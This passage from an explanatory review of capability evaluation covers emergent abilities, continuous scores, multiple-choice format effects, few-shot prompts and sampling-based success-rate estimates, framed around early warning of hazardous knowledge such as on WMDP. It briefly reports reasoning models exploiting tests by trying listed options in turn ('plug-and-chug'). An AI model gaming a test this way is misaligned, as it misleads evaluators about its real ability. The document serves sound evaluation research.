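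For other models, the team relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In an earlier set of hand-labelled cases, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. In its other BIG-Bench test, the team took some tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed jumps in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

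### Progress that both right and wrong answers share

In an appendix to their 2022 paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues had already looked for progress that ordinary scores didn't show. They chose six BIG-Bench tasks, three with written answers and three multiple-choice, on which LaMDA models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs scored close to chance. On all six, the loss on the correct answer fell with scale, even where the ordinary score did not improve.

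On the multiple-choice tasks, the team also tracked the log-probabilities of the wrong answers, which at first rose along with those of the correct answers. The two separated only at a larger scale, over the same range where accuracy rose substantially. The early rise in the correct answers' log-probabilities therefore did not help distinguish them from the wrong ones. One of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

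The average log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers both rose, even after the team normalised the probabilities to add up to one. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model puts 99% on one of two options and picks the right one half the time. Its average log-probability for the correct answer is −2.31. A later model that always gives both options 50% gets −0.69. It has gained 1.6 nats by becoming less confident, without learning any answers, and the average for the wrong option rises by the same amount. The Brier score also improves, from 0.98 to 0.50, but the average probability of the correct answer is 50% for both models.

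A smoothly improving Brier score is a sign of ability only if it beats the score for equal shares. Some of the smooth improvement in the 2023 paper may have come from LaMDA models becoming less confident in their guesses. A developer can guard against this by averaging choice shares directly instead of their logarithms or squares. If a model's preferences are unrelated to the right answers, and the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the average choice share is 1/*k* however confident the model is.

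### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, gave the most direct reply to the metric argument. They compared models by pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the next token of ordinary text. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training.

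On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The probability of the correct choice began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

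On two broad knowledge exams that resemble WMDP in format, the probability of the correct choice gave evaluators little or no warning before accuracy rose. The averages may hide some earlier changes, since Wu and Lo found that performance on easy and hard MMLU questions can move in opposite directions. The loss threshold might itself serve as a warning sign for later models, but its value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokeniser. Du and colleagues note that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable.

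*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides further evidence against a pure metric effect. Training runs on counting and addition that differed only in their random seeds tended to split into successes and failures. The split remained, most clearly for addition, when the study replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the lowest probability that a model gave to any token of the correct answer. If accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, they should have merged under this measure.

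Partial credit did not always smooth the curves either. When Wei and colleagues rescored three written-answer tasks with metrics that reward incomplete matches, performance still rose sharply at the same scale. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei adds that on one of the six tasks, transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a kink that smaller models would not have predicted. He also defends strict metrics because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 reveals little about whether the model can add.

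The same point applies to dangerous tasks. If an attack takes 20 steps and every one must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of success from about 1% to 36%. That jump is a real change in what an attacker can do, even if the model improved gradually. Because the overall chance depends on each step's reliability, an evaluator might be able to predict the jump by measuring the steps individually.

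Both sides of the "mirage" debate found that the probability of a correct answer can improve while accuracy is near zero. When the metric requires an exact answer several tokens long, it explains much of the apparent jump in accuracy. It explains less on MMLU, where a continuous score also stayed flat. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it could predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

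### How wrong options weaken the trend

Schaeffer later worked with a different team and reached a less optimistic conclusion about continuous scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines each step from log-probability to accuracy to find where the relationship with training compute weakens. The team tested models and checkpoints from five families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

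For each question, the team computed how strongly a score correlated with compute across the models of one family, then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Converting it to a plain probability didn't change the rank correlations, because the order of the models stayed the same. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the options, which gives the choice share, cut the figure to about 40%. Switching from the choice share to the Brier score changed the figure little, but switching to accuracy lowered it again.

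The fall to 40% comes from the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other 0.6 is split evenly among the three wrong options, but incorrectly when a single wrong option gets all of it. The team found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options both tend to rise with compute, but for a given probability of the correct option, the total for the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options can change which one, if any, is more probable than the correct answer.

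In at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the team checked, the correlation with compute weakened in the expected order, from log-probability to choice share to Brier score to accuracy.

Log-probability is not necessarily the best early-warning signal just because it tracks compute most closely. Larger models predict almost any sensible text better, including wrong answers, so some of the 90% figure must reflect the kind of learning in the first two rows of the planet table. Dividing by the options' total removes this shared improvement but also adds noise from the wrong options, and the study does not measure how much each effect contributes to the fall.

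Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran into the same ambiguity in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested whether small models could predict which of two collections would produce the better large model. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gave the right answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With continuous scores, predictions on some benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, were right more than 80% of the time using only 0.01% of the large model's compute.

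On five of ten tasks, the best scores for the smallest models were the raw probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong. The total contains no information about which answer is correct. It can still help in choosing training data, since text that teaches a model to expect such answers may also teach it the subject. But it would be a poor alarm for dangerous capabilities, because a model that had only become familiar with the wording of virology questions could set it off.

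### From a smooth score to a forecast

A developer usually wants to know when accuracy will rise, as well as whether anything is happening beneath it. A common approach works in two stages. The version that Magnusson and colleagues used first fits the loss on correct answers, *L*, as a function of compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*.

It then fits an S-shaped curve from this loss to accuracy:

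Acc(*L*) = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*.

Here *b* is close to the chance level, *L*₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and *k* is negative because accuracy goes up as loss goes down. The first curve is fairly easy to fit to small models. The second is hard to fit if every small model scores at chance, because the data then come only from its flat end.

Suppose the models so far have losses between 2.0 and 1.8 and score about 25%. With *a* = 0.75 and *k* = −10, a curve centred on a loss of 1.2 predicts an accuracy of 25.2% for the best of them, and a curve centred on 0.8 predicts 25.0%. No test of ordinary size could distinguish the two. But if each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1, reaching the rise on the second curve takes 16 times as much compute as on the first. A smooth loss curve is therefore not enough to predict when accuracy will jump unless at least a few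 models already score above chance, or the loss at which the rise occurs is known from an earlier model family.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants of this method, and none chose training data more efficiently than ranking small models of one size. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also points out that these forecasts were designed for tests where the model ranks listed options, and that it is not obvious which loss to use when the score is the share of programs that work or of answers that match exactly. Another approach is to fine-tune small models until they score above chance and extrapolate from there.

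Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured how much earlier log-probability can improve than accuracy within a single training run. He trained six small transformers, the largest with 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. A model counted as having learned a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier. For a task learned at step 6,000, log-probability would pass its midpoint between steps 400 and 2,000.

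At that crossing, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%, and much of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. The models wrote one character at a time from a set of 41. A model that starts by giving every character equal probability has a log-probability of −3.71 per character. If it learns only that sums consist of digits, this rises to −2.30, which is 38% of the way to perfect prediction.

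The midpoint rule also cannot give a warning during training, because it depends on the final log-probability, which nobody knows until training ends. It would count a crossing even in a run that never learned the task, as long as the log-probability improved. Only two of Billa's 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size failed to reach the accuracy threshold, and he had stopped training early in one of those. The experiment therefore shows that log-probability improves before accuracy in models that learn the task, but it provides almost no evidence about how often log-probability improves in models that never learn it. Billa uses accuracy to define when a capability arrives, and he is mainly interested in warning signs inside the network.

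### When the answer comes after long reasoning

All of these scores are simplest when the model answers immediately. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning first, and the probability of an answer then depends on what that reasoning contains. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *r* a possible chain of reasoning, the relevant quantity is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*),

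with the sum taken over every chain the model might write. Nobody can compute this sum exactly. An evaluator can sample some chains and average the probability of the correct answer after each one, but this brings back some of the noise that continuous scores were supposed to remove. By the end of a chain the model has often committed itself to an answer, so the probability is close to zero or one.

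Evaluators also have to average the probabilities across chains before taking the logarithm. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains lead to the solution, after which it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, and after the rest it gives that answer 0.01. The average probability is about 0.20. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.025, an eightfold underestimate. Scoring an immediate answer takes less compute, but it measures a different ability, and a model that solves most problems by reasoning step by step could still do badly at it.

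Evaluators can also supply the reasoning themselves, by taking a worked solution from an expert or a stronger model and measuring how well the tested model predicts each token of it. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used this approach to predict the scores of large models from those of small ones. They tracked a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model through training on the same data, and fitted curves relating the small model's score to the large model's accuracy on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and coding.

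The small model's accuracy predicted the large model's accuracy poorly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy fell during training while the large model improved. The table shows the average share of variation in the large model's accuracy that each measure of the small model explained.

| Measure of the small model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 19% |
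| Accuracy | 30% |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answer text | 49% |
| Loss on a stronger model's reasoning | 87% |
| The same loss, with tokens weighted by importance | 87% |

The plain probability of the correct answer gave a worse signal than accuracy, so continuous scores are not always better. The choice of text mattered most. Koh and colleagues suggest that small models give useful probabilities only for text that resembles their training data. Bare answers and stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct" are unusual in that data, while continuous explanations are common. On five of the benchmarks, replacing the supplied answers with reasoning written by a stronger model lowered the small model's average loss by about 75%.

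Their full method, rBridge, multiplies the loss on each token by the stronger model's confidence in it, so that an essential step counts for more than a line break. In this experiment, this weighting improved the fit by less than one percentage point. The fits also used the large model's results, which a developer would not have for an ability no model has shown yet. In a later test that was closer to a forecast, the team fitted the curve on one training dataset and applied it to another to predict a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five benchmarks. Four predictions were within 1.5 points, and the fifth was almost 10 points too high.

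These scores are harder to compare between model families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Rankings by rBridge had an average correlation of only 0.33 with rankings by accuracy, about the same as the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The team also computed 80 measures of how each model predicted solutions written by stronger models, including how often the model's first choice matched the next token in the solution and how uncertain the model was at each point. A combination of these measures, fitted on four benchmarks and tested on two others, reached a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy rankings.

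That result depends on other benchmarks where the models' accuracies already differ, so that the method can learn which measures matter. It also concerns only the order of models, and a correct ranking may not show whether the best model is close to solving the task.

A more basic limitation of reference solutions is that, at every token, the tested model sees all the correct steps before it, including ones it would never have found. Patel and colleagues treat this as a strength, since a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps. But a model can be much better at recognising those steps than at finding them. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one insight, expressed in a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. Raising that probability to 0.9 would lower the average loss by only 0.007 nats per token, although it could determine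 whether the model ever solves the problem alone.

### Who can compute these scores

Every probability-based score requires the model's probability for a text the evaluator has chosen, whether or not the model would write it. The developer can compute this for any checkpoint by running the text through the model once, as can anyone who has downloaded the weights, but an outside auditor who sees only the model's replies cannot. An interface that also reports probabilities for the few most likely tokens helps only if the correct answer is among them, which is least likely when the model's ability is weak.

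An auditor without direct access to a model's answer probabilities can use repeated sampling instead. By the rule of three, reliably finding an answer with a probability of 1% takes about 300 samples. Among methods that score worked solutions, rBridge needs the stronger model's probabilities as well as its text to compute its weights, while Patel and colleagues' method needs only the text, which human experts or closed models can supply.

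Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lower the probability of every hazardous answer, right or wrong, so its log-probabilities may fall while its knowledge stays the same. The choice share should be less affected, because a reduction that applies equally to all the options cancels out. Developers can avoid much of the problem by scoring checkpoints from before refusal training, but outsiders seldom have access to these.

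None of the experiments above measured a dangerous capability, and the methods that rely on reasoning would be awkward to use for one. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP already include right and wrong answers screened for sensitive content. A score based on worked solutions would require an expert to write out each step of the dangerous task. The evaluator would have to protect those instructions, which would be more useful to an attacker than a model that still scores at chance.

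## Can question format or worked examples lift a model above chance?

The scores above all depend on the prompt. A multiple-choice question with lettered answers tests more than knowledge. A model that knows Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun must still find Mercury in the list, link it to its letter and return that letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. A model that cannot do this will score at chance on every subject, however much it knows.

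Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this skill with a test called Colors. A typical question states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists yellow beside three other colors. All the finished models in the study could write "yellow" without a list to choose from, so their failures on the lettered version came from the format. The team then ran Colors on checkpoints of OLMo 0724 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100%, even for checkpoints that still did badly on harder tests.

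Models seem to choose an option and name its letter in separate steps. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of two small models to identify the option the model chose. Classifiers could identify that option's position in the list right after the last option, but its letter only close to where the model answers. Both models were already good at lettered questions, so the experiment shows that the steps are separable but doesn't show that weaker models complete the first and fail at the second.

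### Lettered and cloze questions

The cloze format ranks the answer options by the probability the model gives each option's text, corrected for length, so the model doesn't have to answer with a letter. O'Brien and colleagues used this format for their stricter version of WMDP.

Length is not the only distortion, because different wordings compete for probability. A model may know the answer but expect another phrase for it, and an unusual phrase starts at a disadvantage. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, give the example of "whirlpool bath" against "bathtub". For tests with many such answers they score option *a* on question *q* as

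ln [*P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*a* | *u*)],

where *u* is the cue "Answer:" with no question before it. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.001 after the question and "bathtub" 0.004. If their probabilities after the bare cue are 0.00001 and 0.0004, the question has made the first phrase 100 times likelier and the second only 10 times, so "whirlpool bath" wins.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in both letter and cloze formats, with five worked examples in each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, most of the weaker models scored close to chance with letters and above it in cloze. Pythia-6.7B, for example, reached 44.6% in cloze. Size did not fully determine which models could answer with letters, since StableLM2, with only 1.6 billion parameters, scored 50.6% in that format. Cloze underestimated what strong models could do. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7%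 with letters and 69.0% in cloze.

The same change happens within one training run. On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424 stayed at chance in the lettered format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was informative much earlier. The lettered score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The Colors result fits this timing. The 80,000 to 100,000 steps come to roughly 340 to 420 billion tokens, assuming about four million tokens per step, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used for a model of similar size.

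A sudden rise in scores on a multiple-choice test with lettered answers may therefore occur because a model has learned the format rather than the subject. This could also explain part of the threshold Du and colleagues found on MMLU, where the probability of the correct choice rose no earlier than accuracy. If they measured the probability of the answer's letter, they would have missed any knowledge the model could not link to letters.

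*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models without giving them worked examples, and found that cloze was more sensitive on some tests and less sensitive on others.

| Test | Options | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4 | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 4 | 34.4% | 70.8% |
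| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 2 | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Cloze suits tests where the answer continues a text, which resembles what models do in training. Answering by letter suits questions that ask for a comparison, such as "Which of the following is ...?", because the prompt has to list all the options. WMDP contains many comparisons, and O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 of its 1,273 biology questions to make their cloze version. Up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps between the two formats but often did not close them.

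Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the higher score. On 200 questions, this raises a random guesser's expected score only from 25% to about 26.7%. Choosing a format separately for each question is riskier. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and its inputs include the position of the correct answer. An evaluator who used the correct answers to pick whichever format got each question right would raise a random guesser's expected score to 44%.

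### Preferred letters

Even a model that can link options to letters may pick its preferred letter every time, as in the earlier example of a bonus for A. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports this happening in 435 very small models that answered 2,000 MMLU questions. Every model scored within five questions of 24.2% because the top-ranked letter stayed the same throughout, even though the probabilities behind the letters differed on all 2,000 questions. These models had trained on at most 6 billion tokens and probably knew little, but if one had known more than the others, its lettered score would not have shown it.

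Rotating the options can remove the effect of such a preference. Suppose the model gives letter ℓ a logit of *b*_ℓ + *d*_*o* when option *o* is beside it, where *b* measures the model's preference for the letter and *d* its support for the option. The evaluator asks each question four times, with each option beside each letter once, and averages each option's logits. The letter preferences then add the same amount to every option's average. If *b* is 1 for A and 0 for the other letters, and *d* is 0.3 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, the model picks A every time without averaging and scores 25%. With averaging, the correct option has 0.55 and each wrong one 0.25, so the score is 100%.

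Averaging by letter instead of by option estimates the model's preferences without requiring the right answers. The evaluator can estimate them on a few questions and subtract them on the rest. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) introduced PriDe, a correction of this kind, and traced most of the bias to the letters and less of it to the options' positions. The correction works less well the more the preferences vary between questions. It should not create false alarms by itself, because a model with no relevant knowledge still averages 25% after the correction.

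### Building a few-shot prompt

An evaluator can use worked examples to show a model the question format instead of working around the format. The evaluator first sets aside a pool of solved questions that excludes the test questions and close paraphrases of them. Gu and colleagues use five hand-picked examples per test and cite evidence that using more than five rarely changes the score much.

The examples in a prompt should also use each answer equally often, because an unbalanced prompt can push a model far below chance on a task it is able to do. A four-option prompt with eight examples should use each letter twice. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models of up to eight billion parameters on prompts containing eight descriptions labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. Qwen3-8B scored 86% on them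 with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could still read the right answer from the middle layers, but later layers overrode it.

The evaluator then shuffles the examples and repeats the test, because order matters too. Even with balanced labels, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on the dog descriptions averaged 51% but varied by ±39 points across random seeds. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also found large differences when examples of the target task moved from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end. The average score over several orders is a fairer summary than the best score. Any correction for preferred letters should come last and use the same few-shot prompt, since the examples can also make the model prefer certain letters.

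O'Brien and colleagues tested few-shot prompting on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using 16 solved questions held out from the test. The examples did little to raise the scores of models trained on filtered data, especially on the cloze version. This is the expected result, since these models are close to a negative control and should have little of the tested knowledge.

### What random labels reveal

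If a few-shot prompt raises a model's score from 25% to 45%, the examples may have clarified the task, shown the format or taught the model how to get the answers. Only the last would mean that the model lacked the ability beforehand. One way to check is to replace the answers in the examples with random ones.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct answers in worked examples with ones picked at random from the possible answers. It tested six language models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt in most runs. The random answers lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks and 2.6 on classification tasks, and models still usually did better than with no examples. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.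 Using random English words as the answers lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer from the question in the usual way. The examples helped mainly by showing what the questions, the possible answers and the layout look like.

Later work limits this finding. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that random labels usually hurt performance when a model does better than guessing, and that the damage is clearer in log-probabilities than in accuracy. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separated recognising a task from learning it. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task. To test learning, the study replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out from the examples what each symbol stood for. Learning improved with model size and with more examples, but recognition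 did not.

Large models can even follow examples that contradict what they learned in training. In an image task from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 32 examples with shuffled labels cut the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter model from 81.1%, its score with no examples, to 57.5%. The accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The larger model's drop cannot mean that correct examples had supplied its ability, because the model had reached its original score without any.

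The random-label test is therefore most informative when the score stays up, because that shows the correct labels did not supply the ability. If the score falls, the correct labels may have taught the model something, or the random ones may have misled it. The result is easier to interpret on a test of separate facts, because the answer to one virology question seldom reveals the answer to the next. On a task that follows a single hidden rule, a few correct examples can teach the rule.

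### Many examples and step-by-step reasoning

Prompts can now hold hundreds of examples, but models often fail to learn a task from them. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models did not learn new tasks from long lists of examples, and gains typically levelled off after a handful. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the number of examples, peaked and then fell, with a sharp drop beyond 900. In the same study, prompting with three examples worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000.

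A jump in score after one to five examples suggests that the model needed only to see the format. A slow climb over hundreds of examples suggests that they taught the model the task, in which case the score is weaker evidence of what it could do before. An evaluator who tries only the longest prompt may miss an ability that five examples would have revealed.

Reasoning in steps also helps because it lets a model split a problem into smaller parts. Suppose a question asks how much sugar is in 250 ml of a solution with 12 g per 100 ml. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation before its first token. If it can first write that 250 ml is 2.5 times 100 ml, it then only has to multiply 12 by 2.5. Reasoning should help less with recalling which planet is closest to the Sun, because that has no intermediate steps. On the negated questions of NeQA, described earlier, including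 worked reasoning in the examples was enough to make all four model families improve with size.

The worked examples must not supply the missing ability. If they give the model a method to copy, the prompt resembles the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues rule out. Examples about an unrelated subject avoid this while still prompting the model to reason. Visible answer options also let a model try each one in turn instead of solving the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites earlier work that observed such "plug-and-chug" tactics. An evaluator can prevent them by showing the options only after the model finishes reasoning.

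### Beating chance without the question

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 items. If their correct answers had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 180 items, so the models were probably picking up the same cues. The researchers removed these 405 items to make the stricter multiple-choice version of the test, then compared their own models on the removed and remaining items.

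| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 answerable from options | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The model with the stronger filter still scores 6.6 standard errors above 25% on the remaining questions, although the filtered models were at chance on the cloze version. Some cues may have survived, since the team removed only items that all three screening models got right. The model may also be able to recognise some right answers when it sees them beside wrong ones. Running this model on the 868 sets of options without the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

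Shuffling the options does not remove cues in their text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested gemma-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, on WMDP biology questions with the options in all 24 orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order, which random guessing would almost never achieve for even one question. It still chose the right answer to 39 of these in every order when the question was removed. Options such as "All of the above" were usually correct, and the model tended to choose them regardless of position.

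The score a model can get from such cues alone can rise as models improve. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that models given only the answer options, without the question, beat always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models tended to do better. If scores rise with model size, better use of cues could therefore explain part of the increase. To rule this out, evaluators need an options-only score for every model they compare.

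A high options-only score can also reflect real knowledge, because a model may guess the question from the options and then use what it knows to answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks for this by asking three models to reason from the options, choose an answer and reconstruct the question. It reports a shortcut only when the models choose correctly but the reconstructed question does not match the original. Without such a check, an evaluator who subtracts the options-only score may discard part of the ability being measured.

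### Controls, and the best of 20 prompts

An options-only run should use the same examples and allow the same amount of reasoning as the real test, since both can help a model exploit cues. A shuffled answer key tests whether a model's score comes from favoring certain letters. The evaluator keeps the model's answers, randomly reassigns the correct letters among the questions many times, and scores the answers against each new key. If 30% of the correct answers are C and a model always picks C, it scores 30% on the real key and on every shuffled one, so its score shows no ability. This control cannot detect a preference for long answers, because shuffling the key also breaks any link between an answer's length and whether it is correct.

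Unrelated questions in the same format help to interpret a failure. A model that is at chance on both WMDP and Colors may be unable to use answer letters, but if it scores 100% on Colors, that problem can't explain its failure on WMDP. Unrelated worked examples show whether the subject of the examples matters. In the image study, the team gave a 32-billion-parameter model examples from other tasks before asking it counting questions. Examples about the colors of animals raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and the other unrelated examples lowered it, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gains from counting examples.

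All this variety in formats, examples and orders tempts evaluators to report whichever prompt works best. Suppose a model guesses on 200 four-option questions under 20 different prompts, and the results are independent. One prompt's score has a standard error of 3.06 points, and the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about

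25 + 1.87 × 3.06 ≈ 31%.

There is roughly a 60% chance that at least one of the 20 prompts reaches 61 correct answers, the number that would rule out guessing in a single test. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the best prompt would need about 69 correct answers.

In practice the prompts' scores are correlated, because a model tends to repeat its choices when only the examples change. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score falls to about 29%. The evaluator seldom knows the correlation, but can account for it by shuffling the answer key many times and recording the best score among the 20 prompts for each shuffled key. To count as above chance, the real best score has to beat nearly all of these.

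A simpler safeguard is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it once on another, which brings the threshold back to that of a single test. Yauney and Mimno found that they could better predict whether the best prompt would beat chance on new questions by comparing its score with the best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts, instead of with ordinary chance. An evaluator can use that comparison to decide whether to give a prompt the final test. But holding out questions makes the final test less sensitive. Splitting WMDP's 408 chemistry questions in half means a model must know about 10% of the answers, instead of about 7%, for the test to reliably detect that knowledge.

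## How can progress be measured on tasks a model never completes?

Format changes and worked examples help most when a test lists the possible answers. Many dangerous tasks instead require the model to write a working program or carry out a long series of actions on a computer, and a weak model scores zero. An evaluator can still look for progress by letting the model try thousands of times and counting the rare successes, or by giving credit for the parts of the task it completes.

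### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries 100 times will almost certainly see only failures, and by the rule of three can conclude only that the success rate is below about 3%. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil, which fixes the number of successes in advance instead of the number of attempts. The evaluator samples an answer, checks it, and repeats until *r* answers have passed. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is

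*p* ≈ *r*/*K*.

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable. Easy questions finish quickly, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. To limit the computing, Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 attempts per question on a programming test and 100,000 on their other tasks.

Such a small *r* makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it more than an unlucky late one lowers it. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven times the true rate with *r* = 1 and twice the true rate with *r* = 2. Averaging over many questions does not remove this error. An evaluator can avoid it by using an *r* of at least 2 and dividing *r* − 1 by *K* − 1 instead.

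Calculating the probability of a reference solution would take much less compute than sampling, but Hu and colleagues point out that this probability leaves out every other correct solution. It also leaves out other ways of producing the same text, since a model can write "123" as one, two or three tokens.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

A tiny success rate is useful for forecasting if it grows in a regular way. Hu and colleagues derive such a pattern by starting, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, from a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*. They write the loss on token *i* of the correct answer as *c*ᵢ*N*^(−α), with the same α for every token, and assume that a large enough model could bring it to zero. The probability of the whole answer is then

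*p* = ∏ exp(−*c*ᵢ*N*^(−α)) = exp(−*cN*^(−α)), with *c* = Σ*c*ᵢ.

Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log *p*) = log *c* − α log *N*.

The left-hand side is a straight line with slope −α when plotted against log *N*. An evaluator can fit this line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. The values of −log *p* are 11.5 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in size multiplies this quantity by 0.6. If the pattern holds, a 10-billion-parameter model will succeed 1.6% of the time and a 100-billion-parameter model 8.3%. On a test with 100 problems and one attempt at each, the two smallest models would probably both score zero.

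Hu and colleagues tested the relation on two series of models, one trained on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. Each series had seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to the six smaller models and used them to predict the success rate of the largest. The tasks were HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two BIG-Bench tasks, one on working out dates and one on naming films from emojis. The smallest success rates they measured were around 1 in 100,000.

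They made each prediction in two ways, by fitting one curve to the average success rate on the whole test and by fitting a separate curve to each question. Separate curves make sense because success rates rise at different speeds on different questions. Between the smallest model and the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and only 0.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Where a question had too few successes to fit a curve, the team used the loss on the reference answer to help estimate the success rate.

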